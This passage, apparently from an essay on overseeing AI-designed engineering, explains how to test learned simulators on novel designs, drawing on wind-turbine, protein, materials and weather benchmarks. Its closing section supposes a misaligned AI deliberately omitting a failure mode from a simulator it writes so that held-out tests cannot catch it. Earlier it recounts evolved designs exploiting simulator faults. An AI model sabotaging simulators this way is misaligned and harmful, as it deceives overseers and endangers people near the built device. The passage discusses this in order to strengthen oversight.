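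Some predictions of the total power were right by luck. One program put too much force on one part of the blade and too little on another, and the two errors cancelled. A designer who relied on that program would have strengthened the wrong part of the blade. Another program predicted the turning force well and the bending force badly. Intermediate quantities are therefore worth testing as well as the final one. For the flywheel, the overseers could ask the AI to predict how far each rotor stretches at half its bursting speed, if the laboratory measured that.

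One program did clearly better than the others when the turbine faced the wind, even in stall. It solved the equations of air flow in three dimensions, which took days of computing per case, and it could handle only the simplest arrangement of the turbine. Its user said it had given poor results for some other blade shapes. If NREL had ranked the programs by their average error on the cases each had attempted, this one would have gained an unfair advantage by skipping the difficult cases. A custodian should compare simulators only on cases that all of them attempted, and report the skipped cases separately.

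The range from 25 to 175 per cent includes the effect of the people who used the tools as well as the error of the tools themselves. NREL intended the test to include both. The turbine's description included several sets of wind-tunnel measurements of the blade's cross-section, and each modeller had to choose among them and then adjust the figures for a rotating blade. The participants suspected that these choices caused most of the disagreement in the easy cases. At least three teams used programs with the same aerodynamic component, so comparing their results might have helped to test this suspicion, but the published graphs do not identify the teams.

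A better way to separate the effect of the program from the effect of the people running it is to have several teams run the same program without consulting each other. Suppose their predictions have a standard deviation of 8 per cent, while predictions from many teams using many programs have a standard deviation of 10 per cent. If the two effects are independent, the choice of program contributes √(10² − 8²), or 6 per cent, which is less than the 8 per cent contributed by the choices of the people running it.

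The people overseeing the rotor test should therefore treat the user's choices as part of the simulator. They should freeze the table of alloy strengths, the numerical settings and the rules for choosing them along with the program. If another engineer later assesses the new rotor using alloy strengths from a different handbook, the score on the 60 old rotors no longer applies to the method in use.

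Designers can also avoid the conditions in which their simulators fail. Some turbines rely on stall to limit their power in strong winds, while others change the angle of their blades. One European participant said that Europe's industry had been moving towards adjustable blades because the loads on turbines that rely on stall were so hard to predict.

### What later tests found

Later blind tests of wind turbines produced much closer predictions in simple conditions. Bartl and Sætran (2017), in *Blind test comparison of the performance and wake flow*, report the fourth in a series of tests at a wind tunnel in Trondheim, Norway. In 2015, five research groups predicted the power of two model turbines, one behind the other, each with a rotor about 0.9 metres across. The rear turbine's power is harder to predict because that turbine stands in the wake, the slow, disturbed air behind the front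 one. The table compares the predictions with the measured power in turbulent wind.

| Turbine | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 7% too low | 0.4% too high |
| Rear, 2.8 rotor diameters behind | 16% too low | 15% too high |
| Rear, 5.2 rotor diameters behind | 21% too low | 21% too high |
| Rear, 9.0 rotor diameters behind | 39% too low | 26% too high |

In smooth wind, one group's prediction for the rear turbine was 68 per cent too high, although the article's text gives the largest overestimate as 30 per cent. Predictions for the rear turbine had varied by more than 100 per cent in earlier rounds, so they had improved. But some of the improvement may have come from familiarity, because the organisers had already published measurements of a very similar case from the first round. The results are also not directly comparable with NREL's, because the front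 turbine was running at its design speed and was not in stall.

Close agreement among programs doesn't show that they are right. In *Progress in validation of rotor aerodynamic codes using field data*, Boorsma, Schepers and colleagues compared more than 19 programs with measurements from a full-size turbine with a rotor 80 metres across. In a steady wind, the programs' predictions of the main force on the blades varied by only about 5 per cent, but they were consistently about 10 per cent higher than the pressure sensors indicated. Strain gauges on the same blades agreed with the predicted bending to within about 2 per cent, so the pressure measurements may have been at fault. The researchers looked for the cause but did not find it. The participants had access to the measurements, so the test was not blind.

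In outdoor tests, the missing input is often the wind. *Blind Comparison*, a web page of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), describes a test at Bolund, a 12-metre-high hill with an almost vertical cliff facing the sea. More than 40 groups predicted how the wind would flow over the hill, and their predictions were checked against measurements from instruments on ten masts. The most detailed simulations had large errors, partly because the modellers had trouble reproducing the incoming wind at the edges of the simulated area. A simpler kind of model had the smallest errors.

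A larger test had similar results. In *The AWAKEN wind farm benchmark*, Bodini, Moriarty and colleagues (2026) asked 16 research groups to simulate a wind farm over one day. In the first, blind phase, they received only limited measurements of the incoming wind. The more detailed simulations did not consistently beat the simpler ones, mainly because the simpler programs used the measured wind directly, while most of the detailed ones had to calculate it from coarse weather data. The average error was about 11 per cent of a turbine's maximum output for selected turbines in the front row and about 14 per cent for those in the wake of others. The front row stood in undisturbed wind, so most of the error must have arisen before the programs calculated any wakes.

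One simulation predicted the farm's total output over the day almost perfectly because it predicted far too little power in calm, layered air and far too much in turbulent air, and the errors cancelled. When Bodini and colleagues averaged the size of the errors regardless of their direction, the same simulation ranked last. The scoring method partly explains this poor result. A simulation that predicts a real gust ten minutes late is penalized both for missing the gust and for predicting one that didn't happen, while a program that predicts only the average wind avoids both penalties. The delay matters to an operator who has to balance the grid, though it may not matter to someone who needs only the day's total energy.

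In the later phases, the participants received more measurements from the same day, eventually including the output of every turbine, and one reduced its error by more than 40 per cent. Bodini and colleagues warn that such gains come from fitting the programs to a day whose results were already known. Only the first phase therefore counts as a held-out test.

### Molecules and materials

Many simulators of molecules and materials learn from examples instead of starting from equations. This makes the choice of held-out cases more important, because a program can do well by copying the answer from a similar example in its training data. The simplest method is a random split, in which testers pick the held-out cases at random. But chemists who find a promising molecule usually make dozens of variants of it, so a random split puts some variants in the training data and others in the test.

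Testers can instead split the data by date, which imitates real use, where the program always has to predict future results. They can also split by similarity, leaving out of the test anything too close to the training data. For molecules, a common measure of similarity is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one molecule has 40 features, another has 50 and they share 30, their similarity is 30/(40 + 50 − 30), or 0.5. For proteins, testers often line up the two sequences and use the share of amino acids that match.

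Robert Sheridan, a chemist at the drug company Merck, compared these methods in 2013 using the company's own records. Random splits overestimated how well the programs would do on new molecules, and leaving out whole families of molecules underestimated it. Splits by date gave the most accurate estimates. That result applies to a company that mostly makes variants of molecules it already has. For an AI that proposes an unfamiliar kind of molecule, leaving out whole families is probably the better test.

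A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Since 1994, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has run regular blind tests of programs that predict this shape from the amino acid sequence. According to CASP (2026), the organisers look for proteins whose shapes laboratories are about to determine, and give participants the sequences before the results are available. More than 100 research centres took part in the seventeenth round, which closed to predictions in September 2026, and the results are due at the end of November.

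The AI program AlphaFold 2 became famous through the 2020 round, when its median score was 92.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many parts of the protein are in nearly the right place. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that in the 2024 round the participants together predicted the overall fold of every target correctly, though some details were still difficult. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also consider the problem largely solved for single proteins.

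For groups of proteins that bind to each other, the results were much worse. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30 per cent of the targets as highly challenging, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. Each research group predicted only about a quarter of these difficult targets correctly. A group that got 90 per cent of the other targets right would have an overall success rate of about 70 per cent, which would badly mislead someone designing an antibody.

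Drug designers also need to know how a protein holds a ligand, a small molecule that binds to it. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs on 2,600 protein–ligand structures that laboratories had released after the programs' training cutoff. A date split ensures that the exact answers are new, but test structures may still resemble ones from before the cutoff, as many did here. The programs did well on those, but their accuracy fell steeply as the binding site and the ligand's position became less like anything in the training data. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that the programs had largely memorised how ligands bind.

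Later systems may have reduced this weakness. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of the team behind AlphaFold, announced in February 2026 that its new system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on unfamiliar protein–ligand structures. The company measured this itself, and the system is not public.

A program that predicts how strongly a ligand binds can also score well by looking up similar cases. David Graber and colleagues found in 2025 that nearly half the cases in a standard test had close counterparts in the usual training data. A simple program that averaged the binding strengths of the five most similar training examples did about as well as some published neural networks. Testers of learned simulators should use this lookup method as a baseline, because it is much harder to beat than an overall average.

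Testers can also change a familiar case so that the correct answer changes. Matthew Masters and colleagues took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the amino acids around the binding site. In one version, bulky amino acids filled the space where ATP normally sits. Several programs, including AlphaFold 3, still tended to put ATP in its old position. This is strong evidence that the programs had learned where ATP usually binds without learning what makes it bind there, although nobody made the altered proteins in a laboratory to check the result.

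Matbench Discovery, a public test from Janosh Riebesell and colleagues, sets a similar task for crystals. A program must predict whether a proposed crystal is stable, meaning that no combination of known materials with the same elements has lower energy. The test contains about 257,000 crystals that other researchers created on a computer by swapping elements in known materials. They did this in five rounds, with each later round drawing on stable crystals from the previous one, so testers can check whether errors grow as the crystals become less like the starting materials.

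Riebesell and colleagues found that a program with a small average error can still recommend many unstable crystals, because so many candidates lie close to the line between stable and unstable. Suppose 200 stable candidates lie 0.02 electronvolts per atom below the line, and 1,000 unstable ones lie the same distance above it. If the program's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, it will recommend about 150 of the stable crystals and about 250 of the unstable ones. Its average error is only 0.024, but more than 60 per cent of its recommendations are wrong.

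The correct answers in Matbench Discovery come from quantum-mechanical calculations, not experiments. A fast program could get a perfect score by reproducing the results of these slower calculations, even if those results were wrong or chemists could not make the crystals.

### Reporting errors by region

In all these fields, testers should report a simulator's error separately for each type of condition and each level of distance from known cases. The table gives invented results for a program that predicts the power of wind turbines. A blade counts as familiar if the program's builders had data on a similar one.

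| Condition | Blade | Held-out cases | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stall | Familiar | 140 | 3% |
| No stall | New shape | 30 | 5% |
| Stall | Familiar | 24 | 8% |
| Stall | New shape | 6 | 45% |
| All cases | | 200 | 5.2% |

The overall error of 5.2 per cent looks good because 70 per cent of the cases are of the easiest kind. An engineer with a new blade that will run in stall should ignore it and look at the figure of 45 per cent. That figure is uncertain, since it comes from six cases, but it is a clear reason to do more tests before building anything.

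Dividing the record this way leaves fewer cases in each region. Fifty-nine cases without a miss support the claim that the miss rate is at most 5 per cent, but only for the region they come from, so making the same claim for each of the four regions would take 236 cases in total. Six cases without a miss would support only the weaker claim that the rate is at most 39 per cent. The overseers should therefore use a few broad regions that reflect real differences in the physics, such as whether the blade stalls, and should define them in advance, along with the rest of the pass rule.

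They also need to work out where the proposed design falls in the table. They should be especially cautious about a design that an AI found by searching the simulator for a good result, even if it appears to fall in a well-tested region. If no held-out case resembles the design, the report should say so. For a carbon-fibre rotor, the entry should be "no cases" rather than the average error of 2.9 per cent on steel and aluminium rotors.

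## Why a simulator that passed can be wrong about a novel design

A simulator can pass a properly run test on steel and aluminium rotors and still be badly wrong about a carbon-fibre one. Several simulators may fit the old cases but predict different results for the new rotor. The new designs may also include a higher proportion of the kinds of cases that the simulator gets wrong. And when an AI searches for the design with the best prediction, it tends to find one whose performance the simulator overestimates, even if that design is similar to the old ones. These problems often occur together, but they have different remedies.

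### Formulas that agree on every old case

The formulas y = x and y = x + 0.01x⁸ differ by at most 0.01 when x is between 0 and 1. At x = 3, the first gives 3 and the second gives about 68.6, because 3⁸ is 6,561. If every past case lies between 0 and 1 and the measurements are accurate to about 0.03, a few dozen cases won't show which formula is right. Thousands might, but they still wouldn't rule out other formulas, such as y = x + 0.0001x¹², which gives about 56 at x = 3.

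The same thing can happen with rotors. All 60 held-out rotors burst at room temperature. One simulator might treat the strength of aluminium as fixed, while another reduces it as the metal warms. Both would get the same score, but the first would predict far too high a bursting speed for a rotor that runs at 200 °C. To choose between them, the overseers need either a test on a hot rotor or independent knowledge of hot aluminium. Engineers have measured the strength of hot aluminium many times, so that knowledge is easy to find, but a simulator that learned everything from the 140 open rotors would lack it.

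### When difficult cases become more common

Distribution shift is less serious when every kind of new design already appears in the record and only the proportions change. Suppose rotors with thin rims make up 10 per cent of the record but 30 per cent of the designs that the AI proposes. For each kind of rotor k, let p(k) be its share of the record, q(k) its share of the new designs and m(k) the simulator's miss rate on it. The overall miss rates are then

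record: Σ p(k) × m(k)

new designs: Σ q(k) × m(k)

If no kind is more than B times as common among the designs as in the record, then q(k) ≤ B × p(k) for every k, so the second sum is at most B times the first. Here B is 3. The 59 cases without a miss support a limit of 5 per cent on the first sum, so the limit on the second is 15 per cent. The true rates reach these limits if the simulator misses on half of the thin-rimmed rotors and on no others, because thin-rimmed rotors are 10 per cent of the record and 30 per cent of the designs.

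The bound assumes that the miss rate within each kind stays the same, so the kinds must not be too broad. If the simulator is unreliable only for rotors that are both thin-rimmed and large, the overseers need to count those separately. Such rotors might make up 1 per cent of the record and 20 per cent of the designs. B would then be 20, and the limit would be 100 per cent, which any miss rate would satisfy.

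For a kind that is missing from the record, p(k) is zero, so no value of B satisfies the condition. The simulator could be wrong about every carbon-fibre rotor and still make no errors on the 60 held-out rotors.

### The best of a million designs

An AI that looks for a good rotor will usually try many designs in the simulator and propose the one with the highest predicted performance. A prediction can be high because the design is good or because the simulator overestimates it, so choosing the highest one selects for both.

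To see how large the effect is, suppose a design's true quality T and the simulator's error E are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predicted quality is T + E. Because T and E vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any prediction, so a design with a predicted quality of 4 has an average true quality of 2.

Suppose the designs' true scores and the simulator's errors are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions, which are the sums of the two, then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest prediction among 100 designs averages about 2.5 × √2, or 3.5, and about 1.8 of that is error. Among a million designs, the highest draw averages about 4.9 standard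 deviations above the mean, so the highest prediction averages about 6.9, and about 3.4 of that is error. In 2006, decision researchers James Smith and Robert Winkler named this tendency to overestimate the top-ranked option the optimizer's curse.

The held-out score is the same whether the AI later searches 100 designs or a million. Nobody chose the held-out cases for their high predictions, so the errors on them still average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Limiting the number of attempts at the test does not limit this search, because the AI runs it after the test, with the finished simulator.

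The rotor simulator's errors had a standard deviation of about 2 per cent, and rotors from one batch varied by another 3 per cent. Suppose the true bursting speeds of the AI's candidate designs also have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The table shows what happens to the winning design.

| Designs searched | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance that it bursts below 90% of its predicted speed | Average error on held-out rotors |
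|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 1 in 360 | 2.9% |
| 100 | 3.5% | about 1 in 36 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9% | about 1 in 6 | 2.9% |

In this example the search is still worthwhile, because the winner's true quality rises along with its error. Overseers who know both standard deviations can also correct the prediction. If T has a standard deviation of t and E has one of s, error accounts for s²/(t² + s²) of the winner's predicted advantage over the average candidate. Here that share is half, so overseers would halve the predicted advantage.

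The correction fails when errors do not follow a bell curve. Suppose the standard deviations are again 1, but one design in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 to its predicted quality. A test on 60 random cases has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including such a design. A search of a million designs will include about 100, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them. Its true quality will average about 1.8, which is no better than the winner of a search of only 100 designs, whereas the winner of the million-design search would average 3.4 without the fault.

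One remedy is to check the winning design with a second simulator that played no part in the search. If its errors are independent of the first simulator's, its prediction for that design is right on average. The overseers should use it only once, on the final design, because an AI that searched with both would find designs whose performance both simulators overestimate.

### Designs that exploited faults in simulators

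Researchers have run into this problem for decades when using simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes to many designs, keeps those with the best scores and repeats the process. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and dozens of other researchers collected stories from the field in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first released in 2018.

In one story, Robert Feldt was evolving software to control a system that slows aircraft down as they land. Some of the evolved programs quickly got nearly perfect scores by applying a force too large for the computer to store, which the simulator recorded as zero. In reality, that force would have killed the pilot. In another story, simulated creatures vibrated so that parts of their bodies sank slightly into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed those parts back out, which gave the creatures energy from nowhere that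 they used to move.

A test against records of real landings would probably not have revealed the first fault, because no operator would brake an aircraft that hard. The search found the fault because it gave a high score. These cases involved no attempt to deceive, unlike one in which an AI plants a fault deliberately.

The collection doesn't show how often such faults occur, since people remember and report the strangest ones. They also noticed these faults because the results were absurd, and a 7 per cent overestimate of a rotor's bursting speed would not stand out in that way.

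### Feedback covariate shift

Covariate shift occurs when the mix of cases changes but the relationship between a case and its outcome does not. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a version called feedback covariate shift. It arises in design, for example when a laboratory measures some proteins, trains a model on the results and uses that model to choose new proteins. The new proteins then depend on the old measurements, including their accidental errors. The paper's method gives each new design a range of outcomes that accounts for this shift.

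The method builds on conformal prediction, which in its basic form assumes no shift. The overseers rank the simulator's errors on the 60 held-out rotors from smallest to largest. The error on another rotor from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of the 61 positions before, between and after them, so it has a 55/61 chance, just over 90 per cent, of being no larger than the 55th error. The range is the predicted speed plus or minus the 55th error.

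When the designs differ from the record, the method uses importance weighting. Each old rotor's weight is the probability that the design process would produce such a rotor, divided by the probability that it would appear in the record. The range must then be wide enough to cover 90 per cent of the total weight instead of 90 per cent of the cases. The total includes the weight of the new design, whose error counts as infinite because nobody has measured it.

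The weights in the record average about 1, so 60 old rotors have a total weight of about 60. A new rotor with a weight of 3 makes up 3/63 of the combined total, or about 5 per cent. This is below the permitted 10 per cent, so the method gives a finite range. A new rotor with a weight of 8 makes up 8/68, or about 12 per cent, so the method gives an infinite range. That range is correct, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to build the rotor.

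That version needs measured cases that were not used in training. When there are very few measurements, Fannjiang and colleagues use all of them both to train the model and to judge its errors. They try each possible outcome for the new design, retrain the model with that outcome included, and keep the outcomes for which the design's error looks typical. The weights also account for the different designs that the process would have chosen from slightly different data.

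For any predictive model and any number of cases, at least 90 per cent of ranges will contain the true outcome on average over many repetitions of the whole process. This guarantee does not apply to each design separately. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2023), in *Is novelty predictable?*, say that such methods may therefore be unsuitable for decisions about individual proteins and are probably most useful for choosing how to search. People overseeing a single new rotor face the same kind of decision.

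The guarantee also requires that the record could have contained every design the process might produce, and that the weights are known. Each weight depends on the probability that the design would appear in the record and the probability that the process would propose it. Protein engineers often know both, because they make their starting proteins by random changes at known rates and choose the new ones with a known formula. For the rotor archive, the overseers could estimate the second probability by running the AI thousands of times, but they would still lack the first, because nobody wrote down why engineers chose those 200 rotors.

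Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on fluorescent proteins, with a data set in which another laboratory had measured all 8,192 combinations of two options at 13 positions. The true brightness of every design was therefore known. The team trained models on between 96 and 384 of these proteins and varied how strongly the design process favoured high predictions. The 90 per cent ranges for blue fluorescence contained the true brightness about 90 per cent of the time, and never more than 92.4 per cent. But with 96 training examples and the strongest preference for high predictions, many of the ranges covered every brightness in the data set.

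For red fluorescence, predicted brightness kept rising as the search became more aggressive, so an engineer who looked only at the predictions would have seen no reason to stop. Beyond a moderate setting, however, the ranges for those predictions widened so fast that their lower ends became less likely to exceed the brightness of a known protein.

A second experiment used 8.6 million measured variants of the protein shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Moderate searches produced almost no infinite ranges, but in the most aggressive search more than 17 per cent of the designs had an infinite range.

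### Measuring every step of a search

These experiments chose their designs from proteins already measured. In *Beyond the training set*, Damani, Brookes and colleagues (2023) at Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, used the same kind of virus shell but instead made and tested the designs from each stage of a search. They trained one model to predict whether a variant would assemble properly and carry its genetic material, and another to predict how well it would deliver that material into cells. An algorithm then improved the predicted delivery from nine starting points over 15 rounds, rejecting any variant that the first model predicted would fail.

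Damani and colleagues measured about 5,000 of the resulting variants. Prediction error was low on randomly held-out variants from the original data but rose steeply as the search went on. By the later rounds, most of the designs did not form a working virus, although the first model had scored all of them as acceptable. A team that looked only at the held-out score and the rising predictions would have chosen designs from the rounds where the model was least reliable.

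To detect the problem earlier, they trained a classifier to tell the designs from the original training data. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives a variant a probability ρ of being a design, then ρ/(1 − ρ) estimates how many times more common such variants are among the designs than in the original data. A probability of 0.9, for example, gives a ratio of 9. This ratio rose steadily with the prediction error and tracked it better than disagreement among several copies of the model, which is a more common warning sign.

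The classifier needs no new measurements, so the overseers could easily try it on the rotors. But it measures only how much a design differs from the record. A harmless difference, such as paint colour, would raise the ratio as much as a dangerous one if the classifier's inputs included it. The evidence for the method comes from one kind of protein and from the company that developed it.

### Correcting for shift since 2025

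Recent work has extended these methods without removing their main assumptions. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) replaces the single range with a full set of probabilities and applies it to the same virus-shell data. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) covers procedures that people update as new results come in, but calculating its weights still requires knowing how each set of cases arose.

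*ConfHit* (2026) offers a different guarantee, that a set of generated molecules contains at least one that works. The guarantee assumes that a molecule's structure contains everything needed to predict the result. It suits a chemist who can test 20 molecules and needs one success, but it would not help people decide whether a particular rotor is safe to stand near.

*When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics* (2026) shows how well reweighting works when the new cases are very different. Microfluidic devices move tiny amounts of liquid through narrow channels. The study used devices with new shapes and liquids with new chemicals to test ranges that were supposed to contain the measured value about 90 per cent of the time.

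| What was new | Ranges containing the true value, before reweighting | After reweighting | Infinite ranges after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the device | 86.0% | 90.8% | 20.9% |
| Chemicals | 52.8% | 84.8% | 32.6% |

Much of the improvement came from infinite ranges, which always contain the true value but predict nothing. With new chemicals, the remaining finite ranges were more than three times as wide as before and still contained the true value only 66.2 per cent of the time. For one chemical, the relationship between the inputs and the result seems to have changed, which weights based on the inputs cannot correct. For a type of device missing from the data, the method could show the mismatch but not fix it.

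### Weather without precedent

Weather forecasting offers the largest test of learned simulators on unprecedented cases, because the atmosphere keeps producing them and thousands of instruments record the results. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released August 2025) compared AI models trained on past weather with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The study counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it went beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, many of them at neighbouring points in the same heatwave.

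On ordinary days, most of the AI models predicted temperature better than HRES, and all of them predicted wind better. When the weather broke records, HRES was more accurate than every AI model for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. They also tended to go wrong on the same events, so checking one learned simulator against another that learned from the same data may miss errors they share.

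Other researchers dispute this comparison. An AI model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 42 °C, its best prediction is 39, which is too low if the temperature reaches 42. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes predict 42. Testing only on days when records were broken also favours a model that predicts extremes too often, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this second objection. They repeated the comparison on days when a model predicted a record and got the same result.

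In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities before scoring them. Two of the AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, then gave the most informative forecasts in most settings, even for record-breaking weather. But the researchers fitted the conversion to the same outcomes they used for scoring, so it would correct a model that always predicted heatwaves 5 degrees too low. The overseers of a new rotor can't make that correction, because they have no outcomes for rotors of its kind.

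*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two newer AI models, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one, with the European Centre's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Of the heat records, 39–45 per cent were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts. The figures for the two AI models were 9–17 and 11–21 per cent. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics model's figure to 9–16 per cent, but the AI models still had better overall scores for extremes.

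The ranking depended partly on which reconstruction of the weather was treated as the truth. Two widely used reconstructions contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022 but had only 317,268 in common. The AI models clearly won on one reconstruction, and the results were mixed on the other. The models also won on measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. A rotor archive could have a similar weakness, since a sensor may be least accurate at the highest speeds.

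These replies make it doubtful that AI models in general are worse at forecasting record heat. They don't show that the models can predict weather unlike anything in their training data, and Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out such a limit. A record temperature for London in July may be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, so training data from the whole world often includes something similar.

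A better test of extrapolation is to remove a whole kind of event from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained a new version on data that excluded every period containing a tropical storm of about Category 3 or stronger, then tested it on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class.

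The new version was as good as the original at forecasting ordinary weather and weak storms. It failed on the Category 5 storms, and when a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated that these forecasts were less reliable. Another version, trained with the same amount of data removed at random, did about as well as the original, so the smaller training set did not cause the failure.

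Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean. A version trained without strong western Pacific storms could still forecast some of them, apparently because it had learned from those in the Atlantic. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, since different physical processes drive them. Success depended on whether the training included the same mechanism somewhere. This is one experiment on one older model, but it is the clearest demonstration here that an excellent overall score can hide complete failure on a kind of case missing from the training data.

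### Tests of rediscovery

Another way to test whether AI agents can produce new ideas is to withhold recent research and check how much of it they can discover. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to*, an essay on using AI to make other AI systems safe, suggests withholding research from 2020 to 2025.

The best-known test of this kind dates from 2019, when Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a simple language model on the abstracts of about 3.3 million scientific articles. The model gave each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The researchers looked for materials whose lists were close to that of "thermoelectric", a term for materials that turn heat into electricity, but that nobody had yet studied for that purpose. To check the method, they repeated it using only articles published before various past dates. On average,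 its top 50 suggestions were eight times as likely as randomly chosen materials to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

This is good evidence that the articles contained clues to future research, but weaker evidence that the suggestions were good, because the score counts what scientists chose to study. A suggested material counts as a success even if scientists tried it and found it useless, and as a failure if nobody tried it, however good it is.

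Checking whether the materials worked would solve only part of the problem. Suppose an AI suggests 50 materials, scientists later try 10, and 6 work. The success rate is 60 per cent among those tried, but among all 50 it could be anything from 12 per cent, if none of the other 40 would work, to 92 per cent, if all of them would. The scientists chose those 10 because they looked promising, so the other 40 may well be worse.

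A rediscovery test therefore favours an AI that follows the same paths as human researchers. It reveals least about designs that no person would have thought of, which may be the reason for asking an AI. For a rotor, the overseers should record how often the AI proposed designs that engineers later built, and separately record how accurately the simulator predicted those designs' bursting speeds, because only the second result tests the simulator.

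### How far physical laws extend

Some new designs can still be predicted. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe novelty as a spectrum, from a protein that glows slightly more brightly than any known one to a protein that drives a completely different chemical reaction. They add that the problems of shift disappear to the extent that a model captures the true causal mechanism. A learned model may be more accurate close to its training data, but a model built from physics, with little use of data, should be about equally accurate everywhere.

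Engineers routinely rely on known physics to design things larger than any already built. A bridge longer than any other still obeys the same laws of force, and its steel has the same measured strength. A steel rotor 70 centimetres across is outside the tested range, but the stress in a thin steel rim depends only on the rim's speed. At 9,000 revolutions per minute, this rotor's rim moves at about 330 metres per second, as fast as the rim of a 60-centimetre rotor at 10,500. If the archive contains steel rotors that burst at about that rim speed, the larger rotor is much less novel than its diameter suggests.

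The overseers should therefore measure novelty by the quantities in the physical laws, such as stress and temperature, as well as by the dimensions on the drawing. They should also check that each law's assumptions hold for the new design. A larger casting is more likely to contain a hidden flaw, so it may be weaker than tests on smaller rotors suggest, even if the stress formula still holds. Carbon fibre needs a different calculation because it is far stronger along its fibres than across them. Even if both materials are familiar, a carbon-fibre rim on a steel hub may fail in a new way at the joint, where the two stretch by different amounts.

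A program can score well without containing the correct physical laws. Sun and colleagues found that even the version of FourCastNet trained on every storm violated a basic balance between pressure and wind within about 200 kilometres of a storm's centre. A program that starts from the correct laws can also apply them poorly, as the widely scattered predictions for NREL's stalled blades show.

Good physics also reduces the optimizer's curse but does not remove it. In the example with standard deviations of 1, halving the simulator's error reduces the overestimate for the best of 100 designs from 1.8 to about 0.6. Feldt's simulator calculated ordinary mechanical forces, and the search still found the one place where the simulator's arithmetic failed. The overseers should ask how many designs the AI tried before choosing this one, and allow a wider safety margin if it tried a million.

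## When the same AI writes the simulator and the designs

An AI that designs a rotor and writes its simulator can make the same mistake in both. If it has never learned that the layers of a carbon-fibre rotor can peel apart, it will design a rotor with no protection against peeling and write a simulator that cannot predict it. An AI whose goals differ from its overseers' could also understand peeling and deliberately leave it out of the simulator. The held-out test cannot distinguish these two AIs, because they submit the same program.

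### Two simulators with the same score

Suppose the AI proposes a rotor with a thick carbon-fibre rim. Spinning it creates a stress around the rim and another across the rim's thickness, 4 per cent as large, that pulls the outer layers away from the inner ones. Simulator A predicts that a rotor bursts when the stress around the rim exceeds the material's strength in that direction. Simulator B uses the same rule but also predicts a burst when the stress across the thickness exceeds the material's strength across the thickness.

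Steel and aluminium are about equally strong in every direction, and the stress around the rim is always the larger of the two, so a metal rotor reaches the first limit before the second. The two simulators therefore give the same prediction for all 60 held-out rotors, and testing more metal rotors would not distinguish them.

Now suppose the carbon fibre can withstand 2,000 megapascals around the rim, where the stress runs along the fibres, but only 40 across its thickness. Simulator A predicts that the rotor will burst at 30,000 revolutions per minute, when the stress around the rim reaches 2,000. At that speed, the stress across the thickness would be 80, twice its limit. Stress is proportional to the square of speed, so the stress across the thickness reaches 40 at 30,000/√2, or about 21,200, and simulator B predicts that the rotor will burst then. The laboratory's rule requires the rotor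 to hold together at 27,000, so the design passes in simulator A but fails in simulator B.

The overseers cannot tell from the scores which simulator is right, but they can see from the disagreement what to look up. A handbook value for the strength of carbon fibre across its fibres would answer the question. If they had only simulator A, they would have no reason to look. The AI's failure to account for stress across the rim would also have affected the design. This stress grows with the square of the rim's thickness, so a designer that ignores it has little reason to keep the rim thin.

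Researchers call this problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) gives an example from epidemics, in which models that fit the same early data predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. In a simple model, an epidemic's early growth rate is β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day at the start and D is the number of days a patient stays infectious. The rate is 0.2 a day both when β = 1.2 and D = 1 and when β = 0.25 and D = 20. But the standard equations predict that about 1.5 per cent of the population will be infected at once at the peak in the first case, and 48 per cent in the second. Modellers need outside evidence, such as how long patients actually stay infectious, to choose between them.

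### What withholding the outcomes still achieves

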